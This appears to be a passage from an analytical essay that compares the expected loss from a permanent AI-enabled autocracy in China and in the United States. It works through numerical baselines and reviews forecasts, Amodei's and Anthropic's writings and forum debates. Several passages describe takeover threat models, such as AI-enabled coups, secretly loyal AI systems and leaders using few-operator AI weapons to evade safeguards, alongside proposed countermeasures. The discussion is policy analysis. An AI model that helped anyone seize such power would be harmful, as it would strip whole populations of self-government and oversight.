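A κ of 11% means an even chance of a second lock-in within about six and a half years. Some forecasts put advanced AI that close. Forethought lists several from 2023 to 2025. Amodei thought artificial general intelligence was possible by 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected human-level AI within five to ten years. A 2023 survey of experts gave median dates from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition, but progress since then makes the later dates hard to believe.

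κ is the chance that somebody uses the technology in these forecasts to lock in a country. The first entrenchment would already need that technology, so the forecasts are mainly useful for estimating when the comparison could begin. κ depends on what other people would do with the technology afterwards.

The starting date also matters. In the main example, China's expected yearly loss overtakes that of the United States in about 2035, when China would have an 8% chance of being a democracy. If entrenchment is impossible before then, China has the larger expected loss at every κ, based on what we know today. Someone in 2035 who sees that China is still an autocracy should return to the 11% threshold.

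There is little evidence about κ. If each attempt had the 5% chance of success that 80,000 Hours gives to stable totalitarianism, a κ of 11% would require about two serious attempts a year in the same country. 80,000 Hours' estimate of less than 1% for the next century implies a yearly rate of only about 0.01%. Both numbers might be too low for a country that has just escaped entrenchment, because a near miss would show that entrenchment is possible. But a near miss might also frighten the government into taking precautions.

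The two countries could also face very different risks of a later lock-in. If the American authorities foil a coup, its leaders probably go to prison and the next group has to start again. If something stops the Party from making its rule permanent in 2030, the Party will still be in power in 2031, with the same AI and the same reasons to use it. Suppose κ is 2% in the United States and 20% in China. Stopping the first entrenchment would then save 9.0 billion units in the United States and 0.9 billion in China. With the American κ at 2%, stopping it would save more in China only if China's κ were below about 3.2%.

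This is a better argument for prioritizing the United States than the observation that China is already authoritarian. It assumes only that a single setback for the Party would be unlikely to bring democracy to China, not that Chinese people have little to gain from it. Its weakness is that the setback might last. A leader who had resisted automating the army might be followed by another who also resisted it, or by one who began reforms.

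### Stopping one attempt and closing every route

Suppose two American factions are ready to seize power, and each will succeed if the other doesn't. Stopping only one of them wouldn't save democracy, because the other would take over. Judged one at a time, neither plot causes any loss, even though together they end American democracy. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause overdetermined. The second cause could also be a foreign power that would have conquered the country and ruled it just as badly.

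The apparent contradiction comes from asking about two different events. The first is a takeover by a particular faction, which changes little if another would have taken over instead. The second is a takeover by anyone, which determines whether the country is locked in at all. To measure the loss from the second event, we have to compare it with a future in which no faction or foreign power locks in the country, so κ should be zero.

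Real plots are rarely certain to succeed, so the value of stopping one depends on how many others there are. Imagine five independent routes to a permanent autocracy, each with a 30% chance of succeeding if nobody closes it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. Closing one route lowers that chance by 7 percentage points, to 76%. Closing the others in turn lowers it by about 10, 15, 21 and 30 points. The last closure is worth about four times as much as the first because no other route could still lead to autocracy.

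If each of five independent routes had only a 2% chance of leading to lock-in, the total risk would be about 9.6%, and closing one route would remove 1.8 points, nearly a fifth of the total. Overdetermination therefore matters only if lock-in by some route is fairly likely. A charity that thinks the total risk is small can judge its projects one by one. If the risk is large, judging them that way could lead the charity to reject every project as nearly useless, even though together they would be worth a great deal.

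Measures that cover several routes avoid some of this difficulty. Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and ensuring that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Unlike an arrest, which stops only the people arrested, these measures would obstruct a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

The distinction can reverse the ranking of the two countries. If κ is 20% in both, stopping a single attempt saves 1.00 billion units in the United States and 0.86 billion in China, but closing every route for a century saves 17.7 billion in the United States and 36.5 billion in China. Someone could therefore prioritize foiling an American plot and still think lasting protection would be worth more in China.

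Stopping one attempt can also give a country time to close the other routes. Suppose κ is 10% in both countries and safeguards have a further 2% chance each year of removing the danger for good. The country then has a one-in-six chance of becoming safe before a second lock-in arrives. Over 1,000 years, stopping the first attempt would save about 70 units per person in China and 78 in the United States, compared with 1.4 and 5.8 if safety were impossible. In total, China would gain 97 billion units and the United States 27 billion, which puts China first again. Even a modest chance of lasting safety adds more than the few extra years that stopping the first attempt is sure to bring.

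That chance may be much lower in China. Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies, where courts, legislatures and rival companies can enforce them. In China, the Party would have to accept limits on its own power, and a future leader could remove them. Forethought notes that foreign governments could prevent a regime that controls only one state from becoming permanent. But it adds that countries might sign treaties not to interfere with one another, and that AI could make those treaties permanent too.

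## Which baselines do current comparisons of China and the United States assume?

Writers who compare China and the United States seldom state their baseline, which is how each country would develop without a permanent AI autocracy. Most want to know which country should lead in AI, and the loss from such an autocracy is only one of their concerns. But they all assume some baseline, and their conclusions often depend on it.

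### Amodei's order of severity

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists the groups he most fears might use AI to seize or keep total power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own.

He describes the list as "in order of severity", but his criteria are access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression. These make a group more able or more willing to impose a permanent autocracy, so they mostly affect how likely one is. He doesn't estimate how much worse off Chinese or American people would be under a permanent autocracy than without it. A permanent American autocracy could therefore rank second on his list and still cause the larger loss.

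The order also reflects the danger to other countries. Amodei fears that a government with far better AI could defeat any army, and he thinks China is the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Even someone who thinks Chinese citizens have little left to lose therefore has a reason to worry about the Party.

For China, Amodei seems to use more than one baseline. He writes that autocracies today can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders, and that AI would remove this limit. The frozen baseline includes this change, which is the difference between A and L. But he also calls some uses of AI an attempt to "permanently steal" people's freedom. A freedom that Chinese citizens lack today can be stolen from them only if they might otherwise have gained it, as the expected-path baseline assumes, or are entitled to it, as the moral baseline assumes.

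Amodei adds that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be "the default outcome within China". This concerns how likely entrenchment is and does not give a baseline, which is what China would be like if it avoided entrenchment.

Amodei said more about this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He hopes that dictatorships will become "morally obsolete", much as feudalism became unworkable after industrialisation. He also wonders whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have an AI model that protects them from surveillance, which might make the regime collapse from within. If these hopes are realistic, λ is higher than the historical record suggests, and Chinese people have more to lose from entrenchment.

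Patel is more skeptical. He thinks the West was right to trade with China because trade made more than a billion people richer, and he doubts that isolating China would have ended authoritarian rule there. He also suggests that a government like North Korea's could stay in power even with much worse AI than other countries have. If so, keeping China behind in AI might protect other countries without stopping China's government from entrenching itself.

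### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible scenarios. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports, its AI models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses them for repression, hacking and military power. In both scenarios, the United States is a democracy and China is an autocracy.

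This amounts to a frozen baseline for each country, which is reasonable over two years. Even if the risk of an American breakdown is 2% a year, the chance of one in that time is only 4%. At the worked example's λ of 1%, China's chance of becoming a democracy over the same period is about 2%.

Anthropic, however, expects the effects to last much longer. In its favourable scenario, the American lead attracts allies, who strengthen the lead, and the resulting order lasts through the transition to very powerful AI. But at the transition rates estimated earlier, the United States has about a 22% chance of at least one democratic breakdown within 50 years. An American lead that lasted that long might come under an autocrat's control.

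Anthropic lists political stability as one of four "fronts" of the competition but does not analyze it. Amodei writes more about the American risk in his essay. He warns that AI weapons and surveillance need so few operators that a democratic government could get around the safeguards against using them on its own people. A third scenario would follow from his essay, in which the United States keeps its lead and a president uses that lead to end democracy. Stopping chip smuggling into China would not prevent this.

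### Comparing a dictatorship with a democracy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the idea that America must beat China. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says AI's greatest risk is that China "wins global dominance" and the United States and the West do not. He presents a choice between a powerful Chinese autocracy and a powerful American democracy.

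In the worked example, this compares a year worth 0.4 with a year worth 1. The difference of 0.6 is what an American would lose in a year if the United States became a permanent autocracy. It is a poor measure of what a Chinese citizen would lose from entrenchment, which is only 0.1 in the first year. It also doesn't show that a permanent Chinese regime would be worse to live under than a permanent American one, since a year under the American one might also be worth 0.4.

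The comparison makes more sense as an argument about who should lead in AI. Suppose the leading country will set the form of government for the whole world, and a Chinese lead would certainly produce a permanent autocracy. If the United States were sure to stay democratic, an American lead would be better by 0.6 per person-year. If the United States had a 20% chance of becoming a permanent autocracy, the advantage would fall to 0.48, and at 50% it would be 0.3. An American lead is still better in all three cases, but how much better depends on a probability that people who argue for American leadership often leave out.

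niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, tried to put numbers on the decision with a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain inputs. To the author's surprise, racing came out better than not racing. The value that such a model gives to an American victory needs to include the chance that America itself becomes an autocracy.

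On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the risks of AI, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) asks why an artificial general intelligence that served the American government would be better than one that served the Chinese Communist Party. Users who defend the United States mention its courts, free press and elections. One adds that Americans would have a couple of chances to change course before anyone's rule became permanent, while the Chinese might have none.

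These are good reasons to think entrenchment is less likely in the United States, but they give little reason to expect a permanent American regime to be milder, because such a regime would have escaped the control of courts and voters. The American loss would also be larger, since it would include a free press and fair elections.

Another participant noticed that a defender of the United States had praised the values of the American people but judged China by the conduct of its leaders. Under a permanent autocracy, the values of ordinary Americans would matter only as far as the ruler shared them or chose to respect them.

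People also disagree about why a Chinese lead would be bad. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* (2025), one contributor says most people who fear a Chinese lead think China would make the far future less valuable, not make a takeover by AI itself more likely. Another has heard the same people give different reasons to different audiences. A third doesn't expect an all-powerful American government to be pleasant either.

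People who worry about the far future can accept that life under the Party might be comfortable. Their concern is that if a few leaders controlled everything forever, people might never correct the moral mistakes they are making now, and the future could fall far short of what it might have been. This argument assumes the potential baseline and applies equally to a permanent American dictator, so it favours the United States only if the United States is less likely to end up with one.

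A rough forecast of how much of the future autocracies will control also depends on the baseline. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output, so if they never reform (λ = 0) and nobody removes them, they might control a similar share of humanity's future. But if they would never have reformed anyway, they would have had that share without entrenchment, and the only loss would come from harsher rule. If every country changed regime at the worked example's rates of 1% and 0.5% a year, autocracies would govern about a third of the time in the long run, but no country would be stuck with one. A large share of the future under autocracy therefore does not by itself measure the loss from entrenchment.

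*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, another LessWrong essay, does compare matching cases. It argues that the American president and China's General Secretary already hold most of the power they would need to take control. A president could do so without a military coup, because in an emergency courts tend to defer on national security, elections may come too late, and each step can be ambiguous enough that officials go along with it. China's leader would mainly have to replace enough subordinates with obedient AI systems. The essay considers Xi the most likely permanent ruler, but it doesn't address which country's people would lose more.

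### Does repression at home threaten other countries?

The totals so far include only people who live in the entrenched country. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that foreigners have reason to fear a government if it is aggressive, not merely because it is authoritarian. By that standard, the article considers the United States the greater danger, citing the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments and the wars that followed the attacks of September 2001.

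Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, distinguishes three fears that people often conflate: that China might overthrow the American government, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, and that the Party might entrench itself in China so firmly that nobody could remove it. Panickssery thinks conquest is unlikely. China has one military base abroad, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700, and China has settled most of its Central and Southeast Asian border disputes peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the land.

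Panickssery overstates China's restraint by claiming that it has never covertly tried to overthrow a foreign government. Under Mao, China armed communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and Thailand. Panickssery does offer a good counterargument to the broader case for China's restraint by noting that a European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with hardly any army. China may have been restrained because it was weak, and an entrenched Party with some of the world's best AI would not be weak.

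Current Affairs is right that repression and aggression are different, but a government can also affect other countries without attacking them, by giving aid, setting an example, or selling weapons and surveillance equipment. Past conduct is also the wrong baseline for measuring the loss. If the United States already does great harm abroad, foreigners have less to lose from a permanent American autocracy, but it could still make American conduct worse. Public opposition helped to end the Vietnam War, and an entrenched ruler could ignore such opposition.

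### How great powers affect other countries' regimes

Eastern Europe provides the clearest evidence that a great power can hold other autocracies in place. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989, Gorbachev declined to send troops, and communist governments across the region fell within months.

The United States helped build lasting democracies in West Germany and Japan after the Second World War, but it also helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 national elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union, and later Russia, intervened to help one side. The United States intervened in 81 of them.

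The balance of power among the leading countries may matter more than any single intervention. In *Aftershocks* (2017), Seva Gunitsky argues that sudden changes in this balance caused several of the twentieth century's waves of regime change. Democracy spread after the First World War and again after the Soviet collapse, while fascism gained followers when the Depression weakened the democracies and Germany recovered. This fits the finding by Geddes and colleagues that dominant-party regimes were more likely to give way to democracy if they fell after 1990. But such changes have been rare, and the end of the Cold War both removed a patron of dictators and left a democracy as the strongest power, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

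Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries to stifle dissent. Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence for this, finding that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. But the unrest, rather than the imported technology, might explain why those governments then become more repressive. China also exports this technology already, so a permanent regime would add to the harm only if it exported more, or if China would otherwise have stopped.

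### Adding losses abroad

About 6.5 billion people live outside the two countries, so even a small effect on them could change the ranking. Suppose that a democratic great power raises the share of these people who live in democracies by 5 percentage points, and that an autocratic one, entrenched or not, lowers it by 5. Then, for each year in which a great power is an autocracy when it would otherwise have been a democracy, 10% of the 6.5 billion people lose 0.5 units each, or 0.325 billion units in total.

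The next table adds this loss to the main example, with λ at 1%, μ at 0.5% and constant populations. All figures are in billions of units over a century.

| Baseline | China, at home | China, with losses abroad | United States, at home | United States, with losses abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 14.0 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.9 |
| Expected-path | 36.5 | 46.9 | 17.7 | 45.0 |

On the frozen baseline, the American loss is already larger than the Chinese one, and counting losses abroad makes it much larger still, because China is already autocratic and only American entrenchment would deprive the world of a democratic great power. On the expected path, the Chinese loss is larger, but counting losses abroad shrinks the gap to almost nothing. China would have been a democracy for about 32 years of the century and the United States for about 84, so American entrenchment deprives other countries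 of many more years of democratic influence. If the effect of that influence were more than about 11 percentage points instead of 10, the American loss would be larger on this path too.

Over a millennium, losses abroad matter much less to the ranking. The American head start amounts to at most 67 years of democracy, so it can add no more than about 22 billion units to the difference between the two countries' effects abroad. Meanwhile, the gap by which China's losses at home exceed those of the United States grows to more than 420 billion units.

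The 10-point effect and the assumption that the two countries would have equal influence are both guesses. If American democracy does nothing for democracy elsewhere, as Current Affairs' account might suggest, the ranking depends much more on losses within each country. If an entrenched regime would be more aggressive than an ordinary autocracy, Chinese entrenchment would harm foreigners even if China had no chance of becoming a democracy.

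World conquest would cause a much larger loss. Forethought's Tom Davidson thinks the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in AI. Suppose that half of the people outside the two countries would otherwise live in democracies and half in ordinary autocracies. If a permanent American autocracy were extended to everyone, they and the Chinese would lose about 264 billion units over a century. On the expected path, a 7% chance of this would be enough to make the expected loss from entrenchment in the United States larger than that from entrenchment in China, if the latter had no chance of leading to world rule.

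According to the essay on executive power, control of one state doesn't guarantee control of the world, and the result could be a standoff. Amodei fears a version of this in which several autocratic powers divide the world, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and none can overthrow the others. In that case, foreigners would lose most in the countries each power dominated, and the ranking would depend on how many people lived there and how they would otherwise have been governed.
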